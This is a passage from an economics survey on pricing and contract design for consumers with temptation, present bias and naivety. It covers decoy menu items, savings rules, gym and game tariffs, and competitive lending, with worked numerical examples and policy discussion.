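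A buyer tempted downward is inclined to walk out, and buys only if u + τ is at least zero, which means a price of at most (1 + g)q/2. She therefore behaves like an ordinary buyer who values each unit of quality at (1 + g)/2. Anyone willing to buy in the store is also willing to enter it, so the standard analysis of price discrimination applies. If g is uniform between 0 and 1, the best menu offers every quality up to 1 at a price of q/2 + q²/4, and a buyer of type g buys quality g. The seller earns 0.17 per buyer on average, compared with 0.50 when everyone is tempted upward. It could also earn 0.50 here by charging an entry fee of 1 that includes quality 1, but the model rules out charging people who leave with nothing.

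Esteban and colleagues also simulated a mixed population, with g uniform between 0 and 6. Solving their conditions gives the following.

| Menu | Buyers served | Highest quality and price | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item | g above 1 | 1 for 1 | 0.417 |
| Best menu | g above 0.49 | 1.03 for 1.03 | 0.424 |
| Best menu if everyone entered regardless | g above 2.5 | 3.5 for 9.19 | 1.191 |

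The seller adds a range of cheaper items for people with a low g, while everyone with g above 1.51 buys the top item. The published version, *Nonlinear pricing with self-control preferences* (2006), likens the result to ordinary price discrimination under a price ceiling. Here the ceiling comes from buyers' refusal to enter an expensive store, and the last row shows how much that refusal protects them. Esteban and colleagues remark that if people knew only what the store advertised, the store would advertise one small, cheap item and then offer them the menu in the last row.

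### Extra items that nobody buys

When a seller offers only one menu, it gains nothing by including an item that nobody buys, because the item can only add temptation. Esteban and Miyagawa (2004), in *Optimal Menu of Menus with Self-Control Preferences*, found that such items can help a seller who offers several menus to buyers who also differ in how much they value the good. If temptation is upward, the seller can extract the entire surplus, as though it could see each buyer's preferences, by adding items to each menu that tempt only the buyers it wants to keep away from that menu. Galperti notes that this seller screens people's valuation of the good, not their degree of inconsistency.

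Suppose temptation raises the textbook buyers' values for a unit of quality from 3 and 2 to 4 and 3. To sell quality 3 for 9 and quality 2 for 4, the seller has to cancel the high-valuation buyer's gain of 2 from the cheaper contract. The seller does this by putting quality 2 on a separate menu and adding quality 7 to that menu at a price of 22.

- The high-valuation buyer would resist the extra item, since her u + τ is 5 for quality 7 and 6 for quality 2. But the extra item's temptation utility is 4 × 7 − 22 = 6, against 4 for quality 2. Resisting costs her 2, which cancels her gain.
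- The low-valuation buyer feels no such temptation. For her the extra item's temptation utility is 3 × 7 − 22 = −1, against 2 for quality 2, so the menu is worth exactly what it was before.

The seller's earnings rise from 2.50 to 3.25 per buyer, which is what it would earn if it could tell buyers apart. Esteban and Miyagawa found that the result holds however weak the temptation is. In this example, if temptation added only 0.1 to the value of each unit, the extra item would need a quality of at least 42. This isn't a problem in the model because nobody orders the item, but a real seller would need a credible product of that kind.

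The method fails when temptation is downward. In a later version of the same paper, Esteban and Miyagawa (2006) found that the seller then cannot extract the full surplus and charges entry fees, which help buyers commit.

Competition removes the seller's gain in *Temptation, self-control, and competitive nonlinear pricing*, where Esteban and Miyagawa (2006) let several firms offer as many menus as they like. If a firm profits from an item, a rival can win the customer by offering that item alone for slightly less. Prices fall to cost, so the two buyers above pay 4.50 for quality 3 and 2 for quality 2. Neither wants the other's contract at those prices, so firms no longer need the extra items to keep them from choosing it. The qualities are the same as under the monopolist, but the buyers keep the surplus.

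Competition does not eliminate the self-control cost of downward temptation. Suppose a weight-loss programme has u = 2q − p, τ = 0.4q − p and a production cost of q²/2. The best programme by the client's commitment utility is q = 2 at a price of 2. If she can walk away without paying, however, staying in that programme carries a self-control cost of 1.2 and leaves her with a value of 0.8. Competing firms therefore offer q = 1.2 at a price of 0.72, which is worth 1.44 to her after a self-control cost of 0.24. If firms can charge a joining fee of 2, walking away saves her nothing, so she gets the full programme and a value of 2.

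### When resisting gets harder at the margin

In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the cost of self-control rises in proportion to the temptation resisted. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren (2019), in *Contract Design with Costly Convex Self-Control*, let it rise more than proportionally. Their customer is also naive and believes that she will choose by her commitment utility, u, alone. All customers are alike, so the monopolist has no types to screen, and its profit comes from their wrong forecast.

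Suppose a resort sells a basic, a standard and a deluxe package. Temptation adds nothing to the value of the basic package, 2 to the standard and 6 to the deluxe, and resisting a temptation of size d lowers a customer's payoff by d². She signs up expecting to buy the basic package at exactly what it is worth to her. If the resort offers only basic and standard, it can overcharge her by at most 1 for standard, because at any higher price she would rather resist and take basic.

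Now the resort adds the deluxe package, overpriced by 4, which nobody buys. Its pull is 6 − 4 = 2, so choosing basic instead has a self-control cost of 2² = 4. Standard is a compromise that requires less resistance, and the resort can overcharge her by 1.56 for it. With proportional self-control costs the third package would add nothing, but with strictly convex costs the best contract always has this form. The item sold is also always inefficient, because it lies between what is best under u and what is best under the temptation preference. A customer who forecast correctly would refuse to sign.

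### A savings rule without payments

Amador and colleagues return to present bias, modeling a person who knows her β and chooses a rule for her own future saving. As in Galperti's model, only her later self observes her circumstances, here how urgently she needs money, so the rule screens circumstances rather than people. It can forbid some ways of dividing her income, but it cannot reward or fine her, or move money from one set of circumstances to another.

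Let n measure an agent's need for money now, and let her divide an income of 1 between spending c and saving k. With logarithmic utility, the earlier self, who makes the rule, values the outcome at n ln c + ln k, and the later self values it at n ln c + β ln k. Dividing the later self's utility by β gives (n/β) ln c + ln k. A later self with need n therefore spends as much as the earlier self would want her to spend at the higher need n/β.

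Suppose n is equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 1.5, and β = 0.8. When n is above 1.2, n/β is above 1.5, so the later self wants to spend more than the earlier self would approve of even at the highest possible n. Letting spending rise with need in this range only makes the overspending worse. A minimum level of saving prevents this, and Amador and colleagues prove that the best rule always includes one.

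The minimum should also bind for needs somewhat below n = 1.2. It is set correctly when the maximum spending it allows suits the average need among the cases in which it binds. If it starts to bind at need m, then m/β must equal the average of n above m. Here m = 1. At that need, the later self would spend 0.556 of her income, which the earlier self considers right for a need of 1.25, the average of n between 1 and 1.5. So she must save at least 44.4 percent.

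| β | Minimum saving (% of income) | How often it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none needed | never |
| 0.9 | 42.3 | 27% of the time |
| 0.8 | 44.4 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 48.3 | 86% |
| 0.5 or less | 50 | always |

A minimum on its own may not be the best rule. The earlier self could also forbid a band of spending levels below the cap. Later selves who would have chosen from that band then move to one edge of it. She gains from those who move to lower spending and loses from those who move to higher spending, so the answer depends on how many cases lie on each side. Let F(n) be the probability that need is at most n, and f(n) its density. A pure minimum is optimal if and only if

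F(n) + (1 − β)·n·f(n)

never falls as n rises towards m. The uniform distribution passes. In general the density may fall, but not too steeply. With β = 0.8 it may drop by up to 6 percent for each 1 percent rise in n, and the limit loosens as β approaches 1. If the condition fails, no pure minimum is optimal, and the best rule may even include an option that wastes some of her money.

### Why the degree of bias needs no screening here

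Amador and colleagues point out that a simple illiquid account can implement the rule. It pays the same return as an ordinary account but locks the money away until the later period. The person with β = 0.8 deposits 44.4 percent of her income, and the person with β = 0.6 deposits 48.3 percent.

A bank that offers this account does not need to know anyone's β. Each person's rule divides only her own income, so she cannot gain at another's expense by copying that person's deposit. Her own best rule is by definition at least as good for her as any other, so every incentive constraint holds automatically and there is no information rent. A less biased person would still do better than a more biased one under the same rule, as in Galperti's model, but that matters only to a provider that wants to charge for the difference. A subsidy on deposits would bring back the incentive problem, because it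 would attract people who don't need the lock.

Without Galperti's payments, the saver loses some flexibility, because she saves the same amount in every case where the minimum binds. She must also forecast her present bias correctly. A saver with β = 0.6 who believes her β is 0.8 will lock up 44.4 percent, and the minimum will bind 75 percent of the time instead of the 50 percent she expected.

### Where the predictions differ from two-self models

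Savings rules are much the same whether the agent has temptation preferences or two selves who disagree. When Amador and colleagues added Gul and Pesendorfer's self-control costs, the best rule still included a minimum level of savings. This minimum rises with the strength of temptation and with the cost of resisting it. (One sentence in the paper says the minimum falls as the cost rises, but the proof shows the opposite.) As that cost grows without limit, the results approach those for two selves.

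The models differ in how they treat options that a person would turn down. In a two-self model, these options don't affect what a menu is worth to her. Suppose the high-valuation buyer in the textbook example had two selves, and the later one maximised u + τ. She would ignore quality 7 at 22 and keep her gain of 2, so the seller's scheme would fail. The seller would have to cut the price to 21, at which her later self would buy the item and her earlier self would gain nothing from it. Galperti's unused options deter people in the same way, by leading to a choice they would regret. A buyer with self-control costs stays away at either price.

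Both models allow an agent to pick the same items from a menu, but her choice between menus can show which model fits if she pays to remove an item she would have resisted anyway. In a laboratory experiment, Toussaert (2018), *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, estimated that between a quarter and a third of participants were such people.

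## When both present bias and naivety are hidden

So far the designer has not known only one thing about the agent, either how well she forecasts or how strong her present bias is. In most markets it would know neither. A gym that sees neither β nor β̂ cannot learn both from people's choices at signing, however long the menu, because those choices depend only on β̂.

A person signing a contract values it by what she expects to do under it. Her true β determines what she will do but does not affect that valuation, so two people with the same β̂ rank all contracts alike. In the gym example, take a sophisticated customer with β = 0.8 and a partially naive one with β = 0.5 and β̂ = 0.8. Both expect a visit to be worth 0.4 on the day, so they sign the same contract, but only the sophisticated customer then goes to the gym. For the same reason, a fully naive person signs the same contract as a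 time-consistent one.

This assumes, as the models in this section do, that nobody pays or enjoys anything on the day of signing. Suppose the gym instead let customers choose between paying 2 at signing and 3 later. A consistent customer would pay at signing. A fully naive customer with β = 0.5 would pay later, because her present bias at signing makes the later payment count as only 1.5, even though she does not expect to be biased again.

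### Naive savers in Galperti's model

Galperti extends the savings model to buyers who have a true consistency t and a believed consistency t̂ between t and 1. The incentive constraints concern what buyers want when they sign, so these constraints keep their earlier form with t̂ in place of t. A buyer who believes she is more consistent values any flexible device more than one who believes she is less consistent, whether or not their beliefs are correct, and the provider has to leave her a rent. But the provider's objective changes, because profit and surplus depend on what buyers actually do, and therefore on t.

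In the earlier example, saving costs 1 and is worth either 2 or 0.5, with equal probability. The sophisticated buyer with t = 0.2 had a flexible device, and the consistent buyer paid 0.45 for an account that let her choose freely. If there are also fully naive buyers, who have t = 0.2 but believe they are consistent, they take the consistent buyer's account, never save, and pay 0.45. The provider can earn more by charging 0.20 for saving and 0.70 for not saving. A consistent buyer still saves only when saving is worth 2, and pays 0.45 on average. But a naive buyer's later self will save only if the charge for not saving is at least 0.6 higher than the charge for saving, so she pays 0.70 every time.

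A planner who wants the naive buyer to save has a harder problem, since the same account must serve both groups. If the gap is 0.6, the naive buyer saves when she should, but the consistent buyer also saves when saving is worth only 0.5. Extra options would not help, because a later self who gives the retirement benefit a higher weight never saves less. The consistent buyer's later self gives it a weight of 0.5 when she should not save, while the naive buyer's later self gives it only 0.4 when she should.

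With the smaller gap, the planner gets a surplus of 0.50 from each consistent buyer and nothing from each naive one. With the larger gap, it gets 0.25 from each consistent buyer and 0.50 from each naive one. It therefore prefers the larger gap when more than a third of the people who believe they are consistent are naive. If the naive buyers had t = 0.4, the conflict would disappear, because any gap between 0.2 and 0.5 would make both groups save at the right times.

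Galperti also warns designers to be more careful with unused options when some people are naive. In the earlier example with t = 0.9, the provider added a refund of 100 to the consistent buyer's device to keep the inconsistent buyer away. A fully naive buyer takes that device anyway because she expects to ignore the refund. She then loses 3.90 on average, the same loss that deters a sophisticated buyer.

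### A fixed fee and a price per visit

Few sellers offer contracts as elaborate as Galperti's. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004) studied a firm that charges a fixed fee and a price p for each use, and that knows its customer's β and β̂. At a gym, let b be the later benefit of a visit and c the gym's cost of providing one. The effort of going varies from day to day, with distribution F and density f. Taking δ = 1, the customer goes when the effort is below βb − p, but expects to go whenever it is below β̂b − p. The most profitable price satisfies

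p − c = −(1 − β̂)b · f(β̂b − p)/f(βb − p) − [F(β̂b − p) − F(βb − p)]/f(βb − p).

To see where the two terms come from, suppose the gym lowers p slightly.

1. The customer expects to go a little more often. If she foresees some present bias, each extra visit is worth (1 − β̂)b to her when she signs, so she will pay a higher fee. This is the commitment term.
2. She also expects to save money on all the visits she plans to make, and the gym can add that saving to the fee. But it loses revenue only on the visits she does make, which are fewer. This is the exploitation term.
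3. The gym loses c − p on each additional visit she actually makes. It stops lowering the price when this loss equals the gains from the first two effects.

Both terms are negative, so the gym prices visits below cost. The same formula covers goods with immediate pleasure and later harm, such as borrowing to spend, if b is negative and minus the pleasure replaces the effort. Both terms are then positive, so the price is above cost. Only the commitment term applies to a sophisticated customer and only the exploitation term to a fully naive one, but both terms move the price in the same direction. An outsider therefore can't tell from a below-cost price whether the gym is helping its customers to exercise or profiting from visits they wrongly expect to make.

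Sometimes even the size of the discount is uninformative. Suppose b = 8, β = 0.5, a visit costs the gym 4, and effort is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10.

| β̂ | Commitment term | Exploitation term | Price per visit | Fixed fee | Long-run utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 2.40 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 3.00 | −0.60 |
| 1 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 3.20 | −0.80 |

All three customers get free visits and go 40 percent of the time, which is efficient. Only the fee differs, because the more naive customers expect to go more often.

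The gym could not charge these fees if it did not know β̂, because everybody would take the 2.40 membership. It would have to accept that fee from everyone or give up its sophisticated customers. Galperti cites Jianye (2012), who solved particular cases of DellaVigna and Malmendier's model and found that private information can change the model's results.

### A menu with prices on both sides of cost

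Some sellers of phone plans and video games offer one tariff that charges more than marginal cost per use and another that charges less. *Optimal Contracts for Time-Inconsistent Consumers with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Gao and Guo, 2024) explains this as an attempt to sort customers by their beliefs. Customers in the model are time-inconsistent and either sophisticated or naive. The firm knows the shares of the two types, γₛ and γₙ, but not which type each customer is. It offers each type a contract with a single per-use price, pₛ or pₙ.

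Gao and Guo divide the value of a contract into two parts. The real surplus T(p) is the value of the customer's actual use, measured by her long-run preferences, minus the cost of providing it. The illusory surplus I(p) is the extra value that a naive customer wrongly expects. It corresponds to Grubb's fictional surplus.

In the paper's web appendix, Gao and Guo show that hidden beliefs cause no distortion under perfect competition. Firms choose pₛ to maximise T and pₙ to maximise T + I, and leave customers with the whole surplus. Each type then gets the break-even contract that looks best to her, so she does not want the other. For temptation goods, both prices are above marginal cost. A menu with one price above marginal cost and one below therefore requires some market power in this model.

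For a monopolist, the same two surplus functions lead to a different menu.

1. The sophisticated customer's contract leaves her with nothing.
2. A naive customer who took that contract would expect to gain I(pₛ). The monopolist must therefore let her expect the same gain from her own contract.
3. Average profit is γₛT(pₛ) + γₙ[T(pₙ) + I(pₙ) − I(pₛ)].

The monopolist charges the naive customer the same per-use price as it would if it could recognise her, but it moves the sophisticated customer's price away from the efficient level to reduce I(pₛ).

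For example, suppose each evening a player spends on a game does 24 units of harm afterwards. A session costs the seller 5, and players have β = 0.5, so the later self counts only 12 units of the harm.

| Evening | Probability | Immediate pleasure | Worth to the signing self | Worth to the later self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.6 | 33 | 9 | 21 |
| Good | 0.1 | 31 | 7 | 19 |
| Dull | 0.3 | 25 | 1 | 13 |

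A session on a dull evening is worth less to the signing self than it costs. If the seller knew that a player was sophisticated, it would charge 13 per session, just enough to keep her from playing on dull evenings. She would pay more for the other sessions than they are worth to her in advance, so the seller would also have to give her a signing bonus of 3. The real surplus would be 2.60 per evening. But a naive player would want this contract too, because she would expect to keep the 3 and never play at that price.

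The seller can avoid paying the naive player that rent by selling the sophisticated player unlimited sessions for a fee of 6.40. When sessions are free, both types correctly expect to play every evening, so the illusory surplus is zero, as it was for the rigid contracts in earlier sections. The real surplus from the sophisticated player falls to 1.40 because she now plays on dull evenings too, but the seller saves 3 on every naive player. The change is worthwhile if more than 2/7 of players are naive. With equal numbers of the two types, the best menu is as follows.

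| | Unlimited plan | Pay per session |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Sophisticated players | Naive players |
| Fee | 6.40 | none |
| Price per session | 0 | 19 |
| Evenings played | all | 70% |
| Seller's profit | 1.40 | 9.80 |
| Player's long-run utility | 0 | −7.20 |

The naive player takes the second contract because it seems to cost her nothing, and a token discount breaks any tie. The seller could charge at most 1 per session on the other plan, with a lower fee. At any higher price, a naive player would expect to skip the dull evenings and would gain from choosing that plan. The per-session price therefore has to be well below the cost of 5.

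If pleasure varies continuously with distribution F and density f, and h is the later harm, the sophisticated player's price satisfies

pₛ − c = {(1 − β)h − γₙ[F(pₛ + h) − F(pₛ + βh)]/f(pₛ + βh)}/γₛ,

as long as the seller serves her and the best price is not at a corner. The first part in the braces is the markup that would give her the right amount of self-control. The second is DellaVigna and Malmendier's exploitation term for a fully naive player, multiplied by the share of naive players. The price falls below cost when the second part is larger. That requires a large share of naive players, and many evenings on which they would wrongly expect to resist, compared with the number on which the later self is only just tempted. It cannot happen with a uniform distribution, because the second part is then only a fraction γₙ of the first.

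Gao and Guo report that their main results still hold when some customers are time-consistent. These customers choose the same contract as naive customers. In the game example, a consistent player would sign up to pay per session and then never play, so the seller would earn nothing from her. The seller could get her to play on great evenings by cutting the price to 9, but it would then earn much less from naive players. It keeps the price at 19 unless more than about 70 percent of the players who expect to resist temptation really would.

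People who pay per use are not necessarily naive. In the example, sophisticated players would also pay per session if fewer than 2/7 of players were naive. *Time-Inconsistent Preferences and Strategic Self-Control in Digital Content Consumption* uses data from a Chinese digital book platform where a third of consumers consistently paid by the chapter, even though a monthly subscription would have cost them much less. According to its estimates, this is because a large group of price-sensitive readers are willing to overpay in order to read less.

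### Why less naivety can lower total surplus

Gao and Guo also find that reducing naivety may harm society. The menu above shows one way this can happen. A naive player plays only on great and good evenings, because the price of 19 keeps her away on dull ones. Her use is efficient, although she pays far too much. A sophisticated player has the unlimited plan and plays too often. If one naive player became sophisticated, she would gain 7.20 and the seller would lose 8.40, so total surplus would fall by 1.20.

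This result depends on how many people the campaign reaches. Cutting the share of naive players from 50 to 30 percent would lower average surplus from 2.00 to 1.76. But if the share fell below 2/7 (about 29 percent), the seller would switch the sophisticated players to the flexible contract, and average surplus would rise to 2.60. Even the smaller campaign lowers only the combined surplus of the players and the seller, so someone who cares only about the players would still want it.

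The seller would offer both types efficient contracts if it could observe their beliefs, so better information raises surplus here. It has the opposite effect in the credit market that Kőszegi and Heidhues study in *Naivete-Based Discrimination*. Lenders in that market already provide too much credit, because borrowers who are not sophisticated underestimate how willing they will be to pay interest. Better information about either β or β̂ always lowers welfare there, since lenders use it to increase inefficient lending.

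### Why more bias can lower profit

Gao and Guo find that a higher degree of time inconsistency may reduce a seller's profit and raise welfare. To see how profit can fall in the model above, suppose stronger temptation raises the later self's value for every session by 1. The seller can then raise each per-session price by 1 without changing how often anyone plays, so every session a naive player did not foresee costs her 1 more. This adds to the seller's profit under her own contract, but under the sophisticated player's contract it raises I(pₛ), and with it the rent. Profit therefore falls if unforeseen sessions would be more common under the sophisticated player's contract than under her own.

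In the game example this happens when a quarter of players are naive and β falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

| | β = 2/3 | β = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated player's price per session | 9 | 13 |
| Her signing bonus | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| Naive player's price per session | 17 | 19 |
| Evenings she plays | 60% | 70% |
| Profit from her before her bonus | 7.20 | 9.80 |
| Her own signing bonus | 0.20 | 3.00 |
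| Average profit per player | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Average surplus per player | 2.55 | 2.60 |

As temptation grows, the seller needs a higher price to keep sophisticated players from playing on dull evenings, and a larger bonus to compensate them for the higher price. Naive players demand the same bonus because they expect to keep it without playing. Paying them this bonus costs the seller more than it gains from charging them higher prices.

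Surplus rises for a separate reason. When β falls from 2/3 to 1/2, naive players start to play on good evenings as well as great ones, and sessions on good evenings are worth more than they cost. When β = 2/3, the seller does best to charge naive players so much that they play only on great evenings. When β = 1/2, a naive player would pay up to 21 on a great evening, but the seller charges only 19 to sell sessions on good evenings too. The seller now earns so much per session that the extra sales more than make up for the 2 it gives up on each great evening. The naive players are still worse off than if they had never signed.

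Both changes are small and occur only for particular parameter values. If half the players were naive instead, the same fall in β would raise profit and lower surplus, because the seller would respond by moving sophisticated players to the unlimited plan.

### How much depends on the form of the tariff

A single per-use price makes it much harder to sort people by belief. In the earlier example, u(a) = 2a − a², v(a) = 3a − a² and each unit costs 1. Suppose half the customers are fully sophisticated and half are fully naive. With unrestricted contracts, hidden beliefs don't reduce the firm's profit, as in the casino example. The firm earns 0.25 from each sophisticated customer and 1 from each naive one, or 0.625 on average.

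If the firm can charge only a fixed fee and a constant price per unit, the best unit price is 2 for both types. Sophisticated customers need a bonus of 0.25 to sign at that price, but naive customers will claim it too, expecting to use nothing. The firm can either pay everyone the bonus or serve only naive customers without one, and it earns 0.25 per customer on average either way. It would earn 0.375 if it could see customers' beliefs. The restriction on the tariff therefore costs the firm 0.25, and hidden beliefs, which cost it nothing without the restriction, cost it another 0.125.

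The seller therefore has no reason to distort the sophisticated customer's contract when it can fix quantities and customers know in advance how much they will want to use. The results on two-sided prices, naivety and bias in the last three subsections then no longer follow, because they all rely on the rent that her contract creates. Prices can still fall on both sides of cost for other reasons. Triviza's seller, which can vary the unit price within one tariff, prices early units below cost and later ones above it.

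The game example is different because its players need flexibility. A contract for a single evening can only set one price for playing and another for not playing, so no tariff is more general than a fixed fee plus a per-session price. The rent arises because the seller wants players to skip dull evenings but cannot observe which evenings are dull. This is the same rent as Galperti's, and it goes to people who believe they are consistent.

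Long contracts give firms more ways to separate the plan people expect to follow from the one they actually follow. *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Gottlieb and Zhang, 2021) proves that when the market contains sophisticated people and at least one naive type, each type gets the contract it would get if firms knew its beliefs. It also shows that the welfare loss from present bias vanishes as the contract horizon grows if only naivety is hidden, but not if firms cannot see the present bias itself.

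## Competition between lenders and long contracts

Most of the firms discussed so far have been monopolists. Competition between lenders should help every borrower by bidding away the monopolist's profit. But borrowers who mispredict their own future behavior may still get a bad contract, because lenders compete on how good the contract looks to the borrower at signing.

### A loan with two repayment dates

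Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010), in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*, modelled a competitive loan market with three periods. A borrower receives c in period 0 and repays q in period 1 and r in period 2. Repaying x lowers her utility by k(x), which rises ever faster as x grows. When she signs, she values the loan at c − k(q) − k(r). She picks a repayment plan in period 1 to minimise k(q) + βk(r), where β is the weight she gives the second payment because it is still in the future. The loan pays for something she will enjoy later, such as a repaired house. The interest rate is zero, nobody defaults, and each borrower deals with only one lender.

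Suppose k(x) = x²/2 and β = 0.5. A sophisticated borrower gets a rigid contract under which she borrows 2 and repays 1 in each period. This contract is worth 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 to her, the most any lender can offer without making a loss.

A naive borrower gets a contract with two repayment plans, an imaginary one (q̂, r̂) that she expects to follow and a real one (q, r).

1. Her later self must be willing to take the real plan, so k(q) + βk(r) can be at most k(q̂) + βk(r̂). The lender raises the real payments until the two sides are equal.
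2. The imaginary plan should put all repayment in period 1. Shifting cost from r̂ to q̂ leaves the signing self indifferent, but makes the imaginary plan less attractive to the later self, who will then accept higher payments on the real one.
3. With r̂ = 0, k(q̂) equals k(q) + βk(r), so the signing self thinks the loan is worth c − k(q) − βk(r). Competition drives profit to zero, which means c = q + r. The winning contract therefore maximises q + r − k(q) − βk(r), and at the maximum k′(q) = 1 and k′(r) = 1/β.

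In the example, she borrows 3 and expects to repay 1.73 in period 1 and nothing afterwards. In period 1 she actually repays 1 and owes 2 in period 2. Putting off 0.73 adds 1.27 to her total repayment. She thought the loan was worth 1.5, but by the long-run criterion it is worth 3 − 0.5 − 2 = 0.5.

| Borrower and market | Loan | Repayments | Lender's profit | Long-run utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
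| Sophisticated, monopoly | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sophisticated, competition | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Naive, monopoly | 1.5 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Naive, competition | 3 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under competition, borrowers receive the monopolist's profit as a larger loan, but they repay in the same way. The naive borrower's contract wastes 0.5 under both monopoly and competition.

This contract offers only two plans, but a lender can get the same result by allowing small delays in repayment and charging disproportionately for them. Heidhues and Kőszegi point to credit cards that charge no interest if the customer pays the whole balance within the month, but charge interest on every purchase if she leaves even a dollar unpaid. They see the same pattern in subprime mortgages whose monthly payments soon jump, pushing borrowers to refinance and pay a penalty for doing so.

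### How a slight mistake can halve the value of a loan

The naive borrower's contract does not depend on β̂. Her later self finds the two plans equally costly, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 and q̂ also costs 1.5. If β̂ is 0.51, she expects the real plan to cost her 1.52, so she is sure she will choose the other. Her long-run utility therefore falls from 1 to 0.5 if β̂ exceeds β, however slightly.

A borrower who is unsure of her future β loses less. Heidhues and Kőszegi show that if she assigns probability F to being no more patient than she really is, the second payment r satisfies k′(r) = 1/[F + (1 − F)β].

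| F | Second payment | Loan | Long-run utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 0.944 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 2.05 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.000 |

If her beliefs are spread evenly around the true β, F is 0.5 however narrow the spread, so a sudden loss of only 0.056 remains. In Eliaz and Spiegler's version of partial naivety, a nearly sophisticated person has an F close to 1 and loses almost nothing. The loss is therefore large only if she is confident in the wrong forecast. Underestimating her self-control does her no harm, because lenders could exploit that mistake only with a loan she expects to repay later than she will, and the signing self would dislike such a loan.

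The loss also requires conflicting preferences. Heidhues and Kőszegi consider a borrower whose selves agree but who misjudges how painful one payment will be relative to the other. Competing lenders still give her the efficient loan, because they design the plan she actually follows to suit her later self, and her earlier self has the same preferences.

### Naive borrowers subsidise sophisticated ones

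Suppose lenders can see β̂ but not β. Sophisticated borrowers and naive ones with the same β̂ then sign the same contract but choose different plans from it. If half the borrowers have β = 0.5 and the other half are sophisticated with a β just above that, solving Heidhues and Kőszegi's conditions gives the following.

| | Sophisticated | Naive |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| Repayments | 1.31 and 0.72 | 0.81 and 1.62 |
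| Lender's profit | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Long-run utility | 1.11 | 0.59 |

The sophisticated borrower now repays too much too early, because a large first payment lets the lender collect more from the naive borrower. But the subsidy more than makes up for this, so she is better off than in a market without naive borrowers.

Borrowers can also sort themselves when lenders see neither trait, provided that those with a higher β̂ are sufficiently more likely to be naive. Lenders then compete harder for them, so a contract that takes more self-control also offers a better deal to anyone who keeps to it. Each borrower picks the best deal she thinks she can keep to. Heidhues and Kőszegi compare her to a shopper who buys the nicest television she expects to pay off within six interest-free months. If she is even slightly naive, she will not pay it off in time.

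### The case for limiting penalties

Heidhues and Kőszegi propose banning large penalties for small delays. In their main version, a borrower may postpone any amount at a single interest rate written into the contract. A sophisticated borrower with β = 0.5 loses nothing, because an interest rate of 100 percent cancels her present bias and makes her repay 1 in each period. A slightly naive borrower makes only a slight mistake, since she postpones and pays only a little more than she expected.

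The table gives long-run utility for β = 0.5, assuming that lenders know both β and β̂.

| β̂ | No restriction | One interest rate for any delay | The same, with interest capped at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (sophisticated) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| 0.6 | 0.500 | 0.996 | 0.898 |
| 1 (fully naive) | 0.500 | 0.983 | 0.889 |

The single interest rate helps even the fully naive borrower here, but Heidhues and Kőszegi prove a general benefit only for nearly sophisticated borrowers. They suggest adding an interest cap if many borrowers are very naive, but the cap takes away the high interest rate that sophisticated borrowers use as a commitment device.

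Sophisticated borrowers also lose from the single interest rate when lenders cannot tell them from naive ones. The rule removes most of their subsidy, so in the mixed market above they fall from 1.11 to about 1, while naive borrowers rise from 0.59 to about 1. Borrowers of both types would oppose the rule beforehand, since each believes she is sophisticated.

Heidhues and Kőszegi see steps in this direction in the Federal Reserve's 2008 limits on prepayment penalties and in the Credit CARD Act of 2009, which restricted interest charges and fees on credit cards. Opponents warned that such rules would reduce lending. Lending also falls in the model, but there the reduction is a benefit. Under the single interest rate, the naive borrowers in the table borrow between 2.1 and 2.2 instead of 3, because they have a better idea of what the loan will cost.

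### Longer contracts

*Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Gottlieb and Zhang, 2021) extends the model to any number of periods and finds a much smaller problem. In its three-period example, a fully naive consumer has β = 0.5 and a lifetime income of 1, and gets utility √c from consuming c in a period. There is no interest and no other discounting. She signs in period 1 and consumes in all three periods, so she is present-biased when she signs.

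1. The imaginary option gives her nothing in period 2 and a large amount C in period 3. The real option gives her c₂ and c₃.
2. To make her later self just willing to take the real option, the firm sets √c₂ + β√c₃ equal to β√C.
3. The signing self expects the imaginary option and values the contract at √c₁ + β√C. By step 2, this equals √c₁ + √c₂ + β√c₃.

Both selves multiply the promise of C by β, so β drops out everywhere except in the last period. Competing firms maximise the final expression, and she consumes 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. To support this plan, C has to be 25/9, almost three times her lifetime income, which the firm can promise because it knows she will not take it.

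With more periods, this repeats in every period. She expects to cut back now in return for plenty later, and then puts off the cut by one more period. Only the last period gets too little weight, and it matters less as the contract gets longer. The table shows the welfare loss for the same utility function and β, with δ = 0.9, a constant income and an interest rate that makes steady consumption optimal.

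| Periods | Loss of a naive consumer | Loss of a sophisticated consumer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| 30 | 0.06% | 3.6% |

The sophisticated consumer does worse because she gets the contract she wants in period 1, which lets her consume too much immediately. If she signed one period before consuming anything, she would commit to the efficient plan, while the result for naive consumers would not change. Gottlieb and Zhang (2021) point out in *Supplement to "Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents"* that consumers in Heidhues and Kőszegi's model sign at this earlier date. Which of the two consumers does better therefore depends on when they sign.

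The original theorem assumed that utility has an upper limit. Citanna, Gottlieb and colleagues (2023), in *Corrigendum*, showed that the market may then have no equilibrium. If the consumer is rich enough, even unlimited consumption later would not make up for the sacrifice in the imaginary option. A lender can then beat any contract on offer by promising still more for later. For example, if β = 0.5 and utility runs from 0 to 1, an equilibrium requires her utility in the next-to-last period to be below 0.5. An equilibrium always exists when utility has no upper limit, as with √c. The loss still vanishes wherever an equilibrium exists, provided that a time-consistent consumer's best attainable welfare stays finite as the horizon grows.

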